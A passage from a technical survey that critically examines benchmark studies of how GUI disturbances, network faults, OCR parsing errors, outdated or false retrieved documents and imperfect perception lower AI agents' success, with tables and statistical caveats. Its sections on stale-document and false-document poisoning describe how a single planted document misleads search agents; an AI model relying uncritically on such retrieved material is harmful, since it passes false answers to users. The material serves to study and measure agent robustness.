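where $N_{\text{clean}}$ is the number of steps in the clean run. The average for each agent ranged from 0.79 to 1.34. Even when both runs succeeded, the average was 0.81, or about four changes for a five-step task.

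But an agent may do the same task differently from one run to the next, even on an unchanged page, because its model's output varies and many tasks can be done well in several ways. Attributing the 0.81 to disturbances would require knowing the same rate for pairs of clean runs. Wu and colleagues ran every clean task three times and could have calculated that rate, but they do not report it. If two clean runs typically differed by 0.7, the disturbances would explain very little of the 0.81.

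The results for single disturbances suggest that the disturbances explain more than that. Among successful pairs, the rate was 0.24 with a shadow behind the text and 1.60 with a pop-up that had a tiny close button. A shadow doesn't move any buttons, so 0.24 may be close to ordinary variation. But the real baseline is probably higher, because 0.24 is the lowest of some forty values and there were only about five tasks for each kind of disturbance.

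A high rate isn't necessarily bad either. Closing a pop-up adds a step, so even a perfect agent would score above zero. Self-Operating Computer had the highest average rate and solved the most disturbed tasks. AppAgent had the lowest rate and solved the fewest, possibly because it stopped early.

Ordinary variation also affects success rates, and Chen and colleagues' figures show how much. GPT-4o completed 105 of their 152 tasks without interruptions and 92 with them. They also report a "robust success rate" of 66.7%, meaning that GPT-4o completed 70 of the 105 tasks again when interrupted. The other 22 successes with interruptions were therefore on tasks it had failed without them, so ordinary variation may also explain some of the 35 failures among the original 105.

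A low-battery warning is unlikely to have helped with the 22 tasks the model gained, so most of those gains were probably luck. Luck would also have made it fail about as many tasks, so the net loss of 13 is a better estimate of the harm than the 35 it lost. A split as uneven as 35 to 22 would arise by chance about one time in ten. AgentCPM-GUI, a smaller model trained to operate phones, lost 55 tasks and gained 5, so the interruptions clearly caused most of its losses. Comparing one interrupted run with one uninterrupted run can mislead about a single task, and Chen and colleagues could have checked this by running the uninterrupted tasks twice.

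### Network and server errors

In *WAREX*, Kara, Faisal and Nath (2025) tested GPT-4o web agents on faulty connections. They placed a proxy, a program that relays traffic, between the agent and the website. The proxy could delay a page and show a connection error, return a server error, or hold back the scripts that make buttons work. The proxy did not lower success when it relayed traffic without faults, so the faults caused the drop in success.

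In the condition labeled "fixed", the connection faults remained and only the prompt changed. The new prompt included instructions to refresh the page after a temporary error and not to go to Google.

| Tasks completed | No fault | Network error | Network error with advice | Server error | Server error with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (660 tasks) | 12.4% | 3.7% | 7.1% | 5.3% | 9.0% |
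| REAL (112) | 17.0% | 4.5% | 3.6% | 7.1% | 8.9% |
| WebVoyager (643) | 42.0% | 2.0% | 41.0% | 30.0% | 41.0% |

With this advice, the agent recovered almost all the performance it had lost to network errors on WebVoyager, a benchmark of live websites. It could already refresh the page before the advice but hadn't done so. As with Tian and colleagues' hints about faulty tools, much of the loss came from how the agent responded to the fault.

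The advice did not help with network errors on REAL, which consists of replicas of popular sites. With it, the agent averaged 19.0 steps instead of 6.3 and completed four tasks instead of five. Each benchmark came with its own agent software, so the websites may not be the reason for the difference between benchmarks. Kara and colleagues found, for instance, that script delays of more than 5 seconds hurt the agents that controlled the browser through a program called Playwright, while the agent that used Selenium had trouble only after 30 seconds.

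GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its scores here are weak evidence of how often current agents succeed. But timing still causes trouble for newer models. Of the groups of disturbances that Wu and colleagues compared, those affecting timing, such as slow pages, failed loading and incoming calls, did the most harm, with a relative drop of 35.3%.

### Hidden information, false information and changed tasks

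The other groups in RealGUINoise affected what the page seemed to mean (a relative drop of 26.7%), how it responded to actions (23.1%) and how it looked (16.0%). RealGUINoise groups disturbances by how they work, but their effect on the agent's information is more useful for judging what a clean test leaves out.

| Effect of the disturbance | Examples | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Hides true information | Banner over the text, faint or tiny type, page still loading | Close the banner, zoom in or wait |
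| Gives false information | Fake search bar, misleading title, progress bar on a stalled page | Doubt what it sees and check |
| Changes the task | Login page, crashed app, update with no option to decline | Change its plan or ask a person |

Hidden and false information are upstream errors, but when a login page appears, the agent observes it correctly and has to decide what to do. RealGUINoise includes all of these, along with some ordinary page designs, such as menus that open on hover and pages that scroll sideways, so its overall drops don't measure the harm from misread screens alone. The 16.0% drop for changes in appearance comes closest, although that group also includes banners and pop-ups that the agent has to deal with.

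Hiding information may do little harm if one click brings it back. Some of Chen and colleagues' pop-ups let the agent either install an update or close the message. With these, the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B completed 96.2% of the tasks it had completed without interruptions. When the pop-up offered only installation, the agent had to go through it and find its way back, and the figure fell to 41.3%. For AgentCPM-GUI, the figure fell from 82.4% to 9.3%.

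An app crash can leave an agent with outdated information. In one of Chen and colleagues' runs, the app crashed after GPT-4o had typed a search term. The agent reopened the app, returned to the search page and pressed the search button without retyping the term. The search box now visibly contained a suggested term, but the agent's record of its actions still showed that it had entered the right one. Chen and colleagues conclude that the agent relied on this record rather than the current screen.

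With some disturbances, the right response may be to stop. *GUI-Robust* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2025) identifies seven common problems in recordings of people using websites and desktop programs, including login pages, advertising pop-ups, lost connections and captchas, the puzzles meant to keep automated visitors out. Its dataset has 5,318 tasks, 200 of them with such problems, and the agent can choose to wait or to call a person. But the agent works from recorded screenshots, and as Chen and colleagues point out, the next screenshot follows the correct path even if the agent has just made a mistake. The dataset can therefore test whether an agent recognizes a captcha, but not how it would recover after responding wrongly. In RealGUINoise, the agent's mistakes do affect what happens next, but the scoring gives no credit for giving up, so an agent that met a captcha and asked its user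 for help would fail the task.

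## Misread documents and corrupted retrievals

An agent that works with a large collection of documents usually sees only the few passages that a search returns. Developers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. First, a parser extracts text from the documents, typically using optical character recognition (OCR). Other software splits the text into passages of a few hundred words and indexes them. When the agent sends a query, the search software scores the passages against it and puts the best few into the model's prompt. Keyword search scores a passage by the words it shares with the query. Dense search compares embeddings, lists of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

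Documents are parsed before anyone asks a question, so one parsing error can affect every later query. The error can hide a passage from search, and it can give the agent a wrong value when the passage is found. Suppose a parser misreads an invoice for 1,860 euros as 7,860, and the wrong figure goes into the index. An agent trying to explain a bank payment searches for an invoice of 1,860 euros, and keyword search finds no such figure. The agent then searches by the supplier's name, finds the right passage and reads 7,860 in it.

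### Answers from true text and from parsed text

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured both effects in *OCR Hinders RAG* with an early benchmark, OHRBench. They collected 8,561 pages from 1,261 PDFs in seven fields, including law, finance and textbooks. Annotators corrected an automatic transcription of the pages to produce the true text, and GPT-4o wrote questions from it. Zhang and colleagues kept 8,498 questions after removing those that a model could answer without the document and those it could not answer reliably even with the right passage.

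They then asked the same questions using the true text and the output of several parsers. The retrieval score measures how much of the evidence the search returned. The generation score measures how well the model answered when given the right page, and the overall score measures the whole process, using two retrieved passages.

| Text in the index | Retrieval | Generation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
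| True text | 70.0 | 43.9 | 36.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 59.2 | 37.5 | 31.1 |
| MinerU | 50.1 | 36.7 | 30.0 |
| Marker | 56.6 | 35.9 | 29.5 |
| GOT | 45.4 | 27.8 | 24.6 |

These scores measure overlap with the correct text, not the percentage of questions answered correctly. Each score is an average across two search methods and two small language models.

Even the best parser lowered the overall score by 5.0 points, a relative drop of 14%, and the generation score by 6.4 points. The overall score probably fell less because the search misses some passages even with true text, and misread values in those passages never reach the model. The score was low even with true text, so parsing was far from the only problem. With MinerU, the overall score fell from 45.0 to 41.4 for questions about plain text, but from 32.9 to 9.3 for questions about charts.

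Zhang and colleagues also distinguished semantic noise, which changes a document's content, from formatting noise, which changes only its markup. A misread digit is semantic noise, while added commands for bold type or a table written in a different format are formatting noise. To get realistic semantic noise, they distorted the page images and ran real parsers on them. At the most severe level, which affected the evidence for more than 60% of questions, semantic noise cut most retrieval and generation scores nearly in half. Formatting noise did much less harm and mainly affected questions about tables, formulas and charts.

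### Accurate characters and wrong answers

Parsers have improved since 2024, but in *ParseBench* (2026), a test of document parsing for agents, the strongest parser scored only about 90% for faithfulness to a document's content. A faithful parse doesn't guarantee good answers either. In OHRBench, MinerU's text matched the true text more closely, character by character, than Marker's did, but Marker's retrieval score was 6.5 points higher.

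Sun, wangdexian and colleagues (2026) studied this mismatch in *When Good OCR Is Not Enough*, using a benchmark named InduOCRBench. They started with 10,000 documents from business workflows. Most were simple, but 11 difficult types caused a disproportionate share of the failures. The benchmark's 570 documents concentrate on those types, which include watermarked pages, very long receipts, handwriting and tables that run across pages. Ten parsers processed the documents, and GPT-5 answered questions from the ten passages the search ranked highest.

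In one contract, the supplier had to deliver within 60 days or pay a penalty of $2,000 a day. The page also showed the earlier terms, 90 days and $5,000, struck through. The parser read every character correctly but dropped the strikethrough, which left "ninety (90) sixty (60) days" and "$5,000 $2,000 per day". The model failed to identify which terms applied and attributed the confusion to drafting errors in the contract.

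A character-level score doesn't count missing lines, so a parsed document can score perfectly even when lines are missing. Such scores also treat all characters as equally important. *ParseBench-2* (2026) instead ranks errors by severity, and classes a changed digit or a dropped "not" as critical. In an example from *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026), one extra digit made a software timeout ten times as long.

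In InduOCRBench, parsers averaged 82.9% on documents whose styling carries meaning, such as the contract, but only 52.8% of the answers were right. On watermarked documents, the parsers scored slightly lower, at 80.5%, but 90.2% of the answers were right. A watermark may spoil a few words that the model can guess from the rest of the sentence, but the parsed contract doesn't show which price someone crossed out.

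Sun and colleagues also compared the true text with the output of PaddleOCR-VL, the parser with the highest overall score, to see where the loss occurred.

| Document type | Evidence retrieved | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Very wide pages | −21.8 | −20.2 |
| Very long pages | −21.7 | −21.9 |
| Several columns | −19.6 | −32.0 |
| Tables across pages | −11.1 | −22.0 |
| Meaningful styling | −10.6 | −41.2 |

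*Change from true text, in percentage points.*

On very wide and very long pages, both measures fell, which suggests that the search failed to find the evidence. When styling carried meaning, the search still found most of the evidence, but parsing had removed information the model needed.

Average accuracy was 89.8% with true text and 73.5% with parsed text, a loss of 16.2 percentage points. One chart in the paper gives 100% for true text on every document type, but that doesn't fit the reported loss. The loss would probably be smaller in an ordinary archive, which has more simple documents. Some of the questions, such as those about underlined or red text, were also designed to be hard for parsers.

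### Missing, garbled, outdated and false passages

Even when a document is parsed correctly, a search may give the agent incorrect information because the passage is out of date or was never true.

| Fault | What the agent receives | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The right passage is missing | Nothing, or text about something else | The question is still unanswered |
| The passage is garbled | The right passage with damaged contents | Odd text, or the original page |
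| The passage is outdated | An accurate copy of something no longer true | A notice that something replaced it |
| The passage is false | A well-formed statement that was never true | Other sources |

When a model extracts information from garbled text, it can return a plausible but false value. In *From Pixels to Pairs* (2026), a parser read the date 7/6/2016 on a receipt as "7/0z018". The model Qwen2.5-7B then extracted the date as 7/02/2018. An agent that received only this result would see an ordinary date, with no sign that the text had been garbled.

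Agents notice missing information more readily than false information. *DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) replaced the search tool of 12 agents with a model that wrote one document for each query. The model could write documents that were irrelevant, false or untrustworthy in appearance, while the questions stayed the same. The agent SpiqaDR declined to answer 38.0% of the questions when every document was irrelevant, and only 15.2% when every document was relevant but false. Another agent, DR-Tulu, gave wrong answers to 33.8% of questions with irrelevant documents and 59.1% with false ones.

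To test the effect of outdated passages, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger's *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) collected 317 cases in which official guidance had changed in medicine, law, software or the rules of online platforms. They first asked models each question without a document. If a model answered correctly, they asked again with a document that had once been right. In a stress test, GPT-5.5 switched from a right answer to a wrong one on 74 of 83 medical questions. Each test was a single question with one supplied document, so the model could not search further.

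On medical questions, an outdated document changed 37% of a Qwen model's correct answers when the prompt merely included the document, and 75% when the prompt included an instruction to follow it. Many companies give their agents this kind of instruction because they want answers based on company policy, not the model's memory.

Adding dates to documents did little by itself to solve this problem. In 50 cases, Ahmed and colleagues gave models the same old document twice and changed only the date on which the question was supposedly asked. The models' answers changed little. When the prompt also said when the old advice had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B gave the right answer for both dates in all 50 cases. A publication date doesn't show when advice stopped applying, since a policy from 2019 may still be in force.

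An outdated passage can lower accuracy even when the current one is also present. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave models four statements from an agent's memory, including the current answer. Replacing one unrelated statement with an obsolete version of the answer cut accuracy from 100% to 44.6% for Qwen2.5 and to 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. Both conditions had four statements, so a longer prompt can't explain the drop. In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) found that having only outdated passages was worse than having no relevant passage. Models tended to say they didn't know when they had no relevant passage, but gave confident wrong answers when they had an outdated one.

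Few experiments measure how often outdated copies reach agents in use. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) describes a test of commercial search services on 90 public web pages. Anthropic's service gave outdated answers for 20 of them, compared with three mismatches in control runs. The results for three other services were inconclusive because their answers don't show when the service fetched a page. The rate for each user will depend on how quickly their source pages change.

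### One false document among true ones

*DRNOISE* (2026) reports a matched-pair experiment with agents that search repeatedly before they answer. Its 100 tasks resemble business research. In one, the agent has to find the supplier that held a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No true document states the answer, so the agent has to combine certificate records with delivery records. It can do this with either of two separate sets of documents, and both lead to Brindle Components.

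The clean version contains only these records and a large collection of unrelated documents. The other version adds a short trade review that says Orison Fabrication met both conditions. The testers wrote the false documents to look like ordinary business reports, with no hidden instructions to the agent. Each model attempted every task three times in each version.

| Model | Correct without the false document | Correct with it | Clean successes that became the false answer |
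|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 61.3% |

The four models that did well on the clean tasks scored 66 to 88 percentage points lower with a false document present. DeepSeek V4 Flash beat GPT-5.4 by 7.0 points without the false document but trailed it by 14.7 points with it, so DeepSeek would do better overall only if more than about 68% of tasks had no false document.

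In one set of GPT-5.4 runs, every run with the false document also retrieved at least one true record. But the agent searched an average of 4.5 times instead of 7.1, and the share of runs that collected one complete set of records fell from 45% to 16%. When the testers put all the records into the prompt instead of having the model search, it answered all 100 tasks correctly without the false document and 91 with it. The model could usually resolve the conflict when it had all the evidence, but as a search agent it often stopped too early. In some runs it gave the false answer even after retrieving a record that disproved it.

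A general instruction to verify the evidence raised the number of correct answers from 12 to 28. Two versions of a more specific instruction, to check summaries against the underlying records, raised it to 67 and 64. But the specific instruction almost describes the trap, and a developer would rarely know in advance which kind of document is wrong.

The experiment is also an unusually hard case, because only the false document states an answer outright. When the testers replaced one set of records with a true report that stated the answer, GPT-5.4 got 63 tasks right instead of 12. The results show that a single bad document can cause a capable agent to fail, but they probably exaggerate the harm from an ordinary mistake on the web, where a correct statement is often just as easy to find.

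### Several sources for the same fact

If correct statements are easy to find, an agent can compare sources and reject one that disagrees with the rest. Rousseau and colleagues provide some evidence that this works. On average, their 12 agents answered 66% of questions correctly when all documents were good, 57% when about half were bad, and 30% when all were. Accuracy fell 9 percentage points when about half the documents were bad, and another 27 when the rest were too. The first drop may be smaller partly because an agent can search again after a bad result. GPT-5-nano with medium reasoning effort lost only 7 points when half the documents were bad, though it used about 60% more computation, by the paper's measure of cost.

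Some of this apparent robustness comes from memory. On HotpotQA, an older question set based on Wikipedia, GPT-5-mini with medium effort scored 60% even when every document was false. It scored 66% with no search, so it may have answered many of the questions from memory. On BrowseComp-Plus, a harder set that the models mostly can't answer from memory, scores with all-false documents fell almost to zero.

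The simulated documents were also easier to compare than real ones often are. The true documents drew on the same evidence and agreed with each other, while each false one had its own errors. On the real web, one site may copy another's mistake, so five matching pages may all come from one source. A company's archive may hold only one copy of an invoice, with no other copy to compare it with.

### Reading the page image

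A system can avoid some parsing errors by working from an image of the page, which would preserve the lines through the old terms in the contract. When Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5 images of the retrieved pages instead of their parsed text, accuracy on documents with meaningful styling rose from 40.3% to 51.6%, recovering about a quarter of the loss from parsing. Across all document types, though, average accuracy fell from 73.5% to 52.9%. The search in this test still used parsed text, so images could not help find a passage that a parsing error had hidden.

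*Lost in OCR Translation?* (Most, Winjum and colleagues, 2025) compared a system that searches page images directly with one that searches text from a strong parser. On 4,196 documents from the US Department of Energy, the image system placed the right document among its top five results for 36% of questions, compared with 64% for the text system. The text system kept a large lead even on badly degraded scans. The comparison may favor text somewhat, because Llama 3.3, the model that wrote the questions, can read only text.

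On a public set of document images, the result was reversed, and page images scored 67% to text's 41%. The image system had trained on that set, which probably explains much of its lead. The two text systems used different parsers but have identical scores on all four measures there, so the comparison may contain a mistake.

*OfficeQA Pro* (2026) gives results for more recent agents, which answered questions from either raw PDFs or text from a Databricks parser. The parsed text raised accuracy by 6.0 to 20.3 percentage points, though it left out figures, which lowered accuracy on questions that depended on them. Databricks also published the benchmark, so it had an interest in this result. Giving the agents the right PDF pages, so they didn't have to search, raised accuracy by 13 to 21 points. With both the right pages and the parsed text, the best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, answered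 only 66.9% of the questions correctly.

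## Faulty sensors and tests with perfect perception

Giving an agent the right pages instead of having it search for them is one case of a more general experiment. The tester runs an agent once on its own perception and once on the true state of the world, then attributes the difference in success to perception errors. Researchers call the second condition perfect perception, or oracle perception. Simulated homes suit this experiment because the simulator already stores the position and condition of every object, so the tester can give the agent that record instead of having it interpret camera images.

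Suppose a household robot completes 60% of its tasks with its own camera and 70% with a true list of the objects in view. Perception costs it 10 percentage points. It still fails 30% of tasks when it knows exactly what is in front of it, and a better camera won't fix those. To compare tests with different success rates, the gain can be expressed as a share of the failures:

$$\text{share of failures removed} = \frac{S_{\text{true}} - S_{\text{own}}}{1 - S_{\text{own}}}$$

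where $S_{\text{own}}$ is success with the agent's own perception and $S_{\text{true}}$ is success with the true state. For the robot, the share is 0.10 / 0.40, or 25%.

### When the difference misleads

Tests that give an agent the true state often present it in an easier format. In *Learning Visual Spatial Planning from Symbolic State via Modality-Gap-Aware Self-Distillation*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models on grid puzzles that involved crossing a frozen lake without falling into a hole, finding a way through a maze, or carrying a printer to a table. Qwen3-VL-4B solved an average of 11.2% of the puzzles from an image of the grid and 36.9% from text that gave the exact position of everything. The larger Qwen3-VL-8B solved 17.2% from images and 43.1% from text.

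Misread images may not account for all of these gains, because a list of coordinates can be easier to reason about than a picture, even if the model reads the picture perfectly. A fairer comparison would have the model write down what it sees in the same text format and then plan from that text. Any remaining difference would come from errors in the description.

A simulator also contains information that no sensor could detect, such as what is inside a closed cupboard. If the tester gives the agent this information, the agent no longer has to search, and the difference between its scores with perfect perception and with faulty sensors overstates how much better perception could help.

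The difference also depends on how good the rest of the agent is. Suppose an agent perceives correctly in 80% of tasks and, independently, plans correctly in 50%. It succeeds in 40% of tasks, and perfect perception raises this to 50%, a gain of 10 points. If it planned correctly in 90% of tasks, perfect perception would raise its success rate from 72% to 90%, a gain of 18 points. A small gain can therefore mean either that the agent already perceives well or that it often fails for other reasons.

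### Random misses and a real vision model

In *PRISM*, Lim, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 300 tasks in five simulated apartments. Some instructions name the objects, while others leave the agent to work out the goal, such as finding a bed for someone who says "I'm tired". In the main experiments, the simulator gives the agent a true list of the objects in view. On a smaller set of tasks, they also deleted some objects from this list at random, or had a vision model identify the objects from the camera image. The agent received a list in every condition, so a change of format can't explain differences in performance between conditions.

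| Source of GPT-5.2's object list | Tasks completed | Average actions | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 74.0% | 26.6 | 113,100 |
| Simulator, 20% of objects dropped | 72.0% | 26.6 | 108,200 |
| Simulator, 40% of objects dropped | 64.0% | 31.0 | 126,600 |
| Vision model | 62.0% | 34.0 | 211,800 |

Lim and colleagues describe this set as 45 tasks and give neither the number of runs nor error bars. Running each task once can't produce a success rate of 74.0%, because 33 successes out of 45 make 73.3% and 34 make 75.6%. Every success rate they report for the set is an even whole-number percentage, as it would be with 50 runs, so each run probably accounts for 2 percentage points.

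If so, the agent had one fewer success when 20% of objects were dropped, five fewer when 40% were dropped, and six fewer with the vision model. A difference of one is too small to trust, whether it is the loss at 20% or the gap between the 40% condition and the vision model. As with the interrupted phone tasks, even the loss of six could be chance if some tasks changed in the other direction. For example, a split as uneven as eight losses and two gains would arise by chance about 11% of the time. Lim and colleagues report only the totals, not how many tasks changed in each direction.

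They conclude that the vision model's errors were systematic, because it tended to miss or misidentify the objects that mattered for the task, such as a refrigerator. The success rates alone are weak evidence for this, but the agent also took more actions and used far more tokens than in the 40% condition. Some of those tokens may be the vision model's own. The explanation is plausible because a vision model that fails to recognize a refrigerator may fail every time the agent looks. If each look instead had an independent 40% chance of missing it, three looks in a row would all miss it only 6% of the time. Random deletion is therefore a poor substitute for a perception error model, which imitates the mistakes of a real system.

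The experiment probably understates how much real perception would lower the agent's success rate. The vision model only had to name the types of object in view, and the simulator then supplied the identity of every visible object of those types. In all four conditions, the agent also had a true inventory of every room, which no camera view could provide, so even if it overlooked the refrigerator, the inventory still listed one in the kitchen. When Lim and colleagues removed the inventory but kept the true list of visible objects, success fell from 74.0% to 60.0%, a slightly larger loss than the vision model caused.

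Even with perfect perception, GPT-5.2 failed 26% of the tasks in this set, compared with 8% for a person. When the testers removed its running summary of what it had already done, its success rate fell to 38.0%, a drop three times as large as the one caused by using the vision model. On the full set of 300 tasks, all run with perfect perception, GPT-5.2 completed 91.7% of the tasks with explicit instructions but only 72.2% of those where it had to infer the goal.

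### Requests that depend on a gesture or a sound

*OmniSmartHome* (Jung, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that control household devices. A person points and says "Turn that off", or asks the agent to silence a humming noise. The agent receives a view of the room and a recording, and must identify the device and carry out the request. It can call perception tools that transcribe speech, locate sounds, estimate where people are pointing or facing, and recognize faces and voices.

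For the 1,360 synthetic episodes, the testers could replace the tools' estimates with true values from the simulator. They did this with one model, Qwen3-Omni-Think.

| Help given to the model | Right device identified | Goal achieved |
|---|---|---|
| No perception tools | 66.4% | 47.9% |
| Real tools | 65.8% | 47.1% |
| Perfect tools | 69.5% | 51.1% |
| Real tools and guidance on using them | 70.9% | 54.1% |

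Perfect tools raised goal accuracy by only 4.0 percentage points over real ones. They supplied the true locations of people and sounds and the direction each person was facing, but the model still had to recognize who was speaking and work out what they were pointing at. In a separate analysis of four models without these tools, about half of the wrong choices on pointing requests were the device nearest the speaker's hand or body, a mistake that knowing the speaker's exact location would not correct.

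The model also had to decide when to call a tool and what to do with the answer. The guidance in the last row, based on 680 practice episodes, suggests what evidence to gather next. With this guidance, the model did better using real tools than it had using perfect tools without guidance. The practice episodes came from the same generator as the test, which probably helped. Jung and colleagues don't report a run that combines guidance with perfect tools, so it isn't clear how much an agent that already uses its tools well would gain from better perception.

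Over the whole benchmark, which includes 272 recordings of real people, about a third of Qwen3-Omni-Think's failures without perception tools occurred when it had chosen the right device. It achieved the goal in 72.8% of episodes when it chose the right device and 1.3% when it chose the wrong one. Scheduling requests, such as "In ten minutes, turn that off", were especially hard. The model identified the device in 59.0% of them but achieved the goal in only 34.6%.

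Jung and colleagues also ran the opposite experiment, giving Gemini 2.5 Flash a transcript of the request and no image or sound. On pointing requests where the target was the only device of its type in the room, the model's accuracy in identifying the device rose from 82.6% to 87.5%, so it didn't need to see the gesture. When there were several devices of the same type, accuracy fell from 27.8% to 2.8%. A test made up mostly of the easier rooms would show almost no loss of accuracy from imperfect perception, even for an agent that can't follow a pointing arm.

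### Seeing, checking and stopping

An agent that sees an object correctly can still misjudge whether its last action worked or whether the task is finished. Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured these problems separately in *SCOPER*. They gave ten models 870 simulated household tasks, such as turning off any running faucets, and ran each model three times. The model chooses an action, such as opening a drawer, and a rule-based program carries it out or rejects it. Either way, the program returns images and a message that the call has finished, so the model has to judge from the images whether the drawer is open. People completed 95.4% of the tasks, and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, completed 42.1%.

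In the perfect-perception condition, the model also received a true description of every object in view, including its rough position, whether it was open, switched on or dirty, and what it was on or inside. The description left out anything the camera couldn't see and didn't indicate which objects mattered. In the feedback condition, the model was instead told after each movement or manipulation whether the action had achieved its intended effect.

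Wei and colleagues used the original runs to calculate the effect of perfect stopping. They counted the failed runs in which the model met every goal at some point but kept going until it undid its work or ran out of allowed actions. This count is an upper limit on the gain from perfect stopping. It excludes runs that the model ended too early, because nobody knows whether the model would have finished the task.

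| Model | Normal success | Perfect perception | Feedback on actions | Perfect stopping (limit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.1% | +2.1 | +6.8 | +11.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27.7% | +2.6 | +8.7 | +9.2 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 21.6% | +2.1 | +9.4 | +10.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 18.5% | +2.6 | +11.5 | +10.3 |
| Molmo2-ER-4B | 2.6% | +3.1 | +12.3 | +9.8 |

*Gains in percentage points.*

Across all ten models, perfect perception added 2.1 to 3.6 points and feedback added 6.8 to 12.4. Wei and colleagues warn against using these gains to rank the underlying abilities, because the two kinds of help provide different information and feedback is more directly relevant to the task. Judging an action from images taken before and after it also depends partly on perception.

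Still, the true description often showed that an action had failed. If a drawer failed to close and was still in view, the description listed it as open. The models gained much more from being told directly that the action had failed, which suggests that they often didn't use correct information about the scene to check their own work.

The models needed images, even though perfect perception improved their results only slightly. When the testers replaced every image with a black one, GPT-6 Astra's success rate fell from 42.1% to 6.1%. It still carried out 41.5% of the actions in a reference solution, compared with 70.5% with the original images. From the instructions alone, it could infer many of the right actions, but not which faucet was running or whether the water had stopped.

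As in OmniSmartHome, changing how the agent used its information helped more than giving it perfect perception. Wei and colleagues built software that keeps a list of unmet requirements, compares the images from before and after each action, and limits repeated searches and retries. The software receives no true states from the simulator, yet it raised Qwen3.8-27B's success by 18.8 points and GPT-6 Astra's by 4.8.

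The parts of this software also show why gains from separate substitutions can't be added together. For Qwen3.8-27B, the limits on repetition added 3.9 points by themselves and the other parts added 5.4, but together they added 18.8. Without the limits, the model stopped too early less often but used up its actions on extra checking. Perfect perception might likewise help an agent more if it checks its work and stops at the right time.

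### How much perfect perception leaves unsolved

Perfect perception left at least two-thirds of the failures in place in each of these four comparisons.

| Test and model | Own perception | Perfect perception | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, GPT-5.2 | 62.0% | 74.0% | 32% |
| Grid puzzles, Qwen3-VL-4B | 11.2% | 36.9% | 29% |
| OmniSmartHome, Qwen3-Omni-Think | 47.1% | 51.1% | 8% |
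| SCOPER, GPT-6 Astra | 42.1% | 44.2% | 4% |

The rows don't rank the tests by how hard perception is in each, because the figure for the grid puzzles includes the benefit of an easier format, the PRISM figure rests on about 50 runs, and the perfect tools in OmniSmartHome left much of the perceiving to the model. The range still matters to anyone who relies on tests with perfect perception, since one would have overstated GPT-6 Astra's success in SCOPER by about 2 points and GPT-5.2's in PRISM by about 12.

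Luo and colleagues also measured planning separately, on another set of grid puzzles. Given the true state as text, Qwen3-VL-4B produced a correct plan only 35.2% of the time. After they trained it to read the grids, the accuracy score for its descriptions, which penalizes both missing and invented details, rose from 29.2% to 43.1%. But its success in planning from the true state fell to 24.3%, a loss that a test of perception alone would have missed.

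Overall, the training still raised success from images on the main puzzles from 11.2% to 17.7%. A second stage of training, aimed at planning, raised it to 30.5%. Poor planning on these puzzles is partly a limitation of small models, since Gemini 3 Flash solved 67.0% from images without special training.

### Poor visibility that a driving system did not detect

Apart from SCOPER's black images, none of these household tests degraded the camera's view. On the road, sun glare or dust can hide a vehicle from a camera, and the software must then detect that the image is no longer reliable.

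In October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened a preliminary evaluation of this problem in Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a camera-based system that a human driver must supervise. It did so after four reported crashes in which the system was in use and sun glare, fog or airborne dust had reduced visibility. In one, the car struck and killed a pedestrian.

In March 2026, the agency upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, a stage that can lead to a recall but is not a finding of a defect. Tesla's software is meant to detect when visibility is poor for the cameras and warn the driver. The agency said that in the crashes it had reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no warning until immediately before the crash.

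A test with perfect perception could not have revealed this failure, because it would have given the driving software the true position of every vehicle and pedestrian, so the function that detects poor visibility would have had nothing to detect.

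## Tool failures that are announced and tool failures that are silent

A tool failure is announced if the tool reports it and silent if it doesn't. For example, an exchange-rate service may return an error code or a normal-looking rate that is wrong. An agent that receives the error code knows that something went wrong and has to choose a response, while an agent that receives the wrong rate must first notice the problem.

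The right response also depends on how long the fault lasts. A temporary fault clears by itself, so the same call will soon work, but repeating the call won't get past a permanent fault.

| Kind of fault | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Announced, temporary | A service returns "503 Service Temporarily Unavailable" | Retry |
| Announced, permanent | A service returns "410 Tool Permanently Removed" | Switch to another tool, or stop and report if there is none |
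| Silent, temporary | A shop's system returns a stock count of −5, once | Notice that the count is impossible and call again |
| Silent, permanent | A weather tool answers every request about Beijing with Tokyo's weather | Cross-check, then switch tools or stop and report |

An error code often shows whether a retry is worthwhile, but a silent fault does not. A second call can expose a temporary fault by returning a different value, although the agent must still work out which value is right. If the fault is permanent, the second call may return the same wrong value and appear to confirm it.

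### Planted faults in ToolMaze

Zhu and colleagues built ToolMaze around these four combinations. It has 400 tasks, which use 270 simulated tools that look up their answers in fixed tables. Each model attempts every task once without a fault and once with each of the four kinds of fault, for 2,000 runs per model. Each run is limited to 25 steps.

The tasks come in four groups of 100. The simplest are fixed chains of five to seven tool calls in which no tool has a substitute. In the second group, one step has a direct substitute. In the third, one sequence of calls can replace another. The hardest tasks combine several such choices and take 11 calls on average.

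Zhu and colleagues choose the faulty step in advance. If several tools can do that step, the first one the agent calls fails and the others work. The agent therefore can't avoid the fault through a lucky choice of tool, and it always has another way to complete the step. A temporary fault affects only the first call.

They report three measures. One is plain task success. The recovery rate covers only runs that reached the fault, and gives the share in which the agent retried successfully, took another route, or stopped when no route existed. An agent can recover from the fault and still fail the task later. For each run that reached the fault, the recovery cost is

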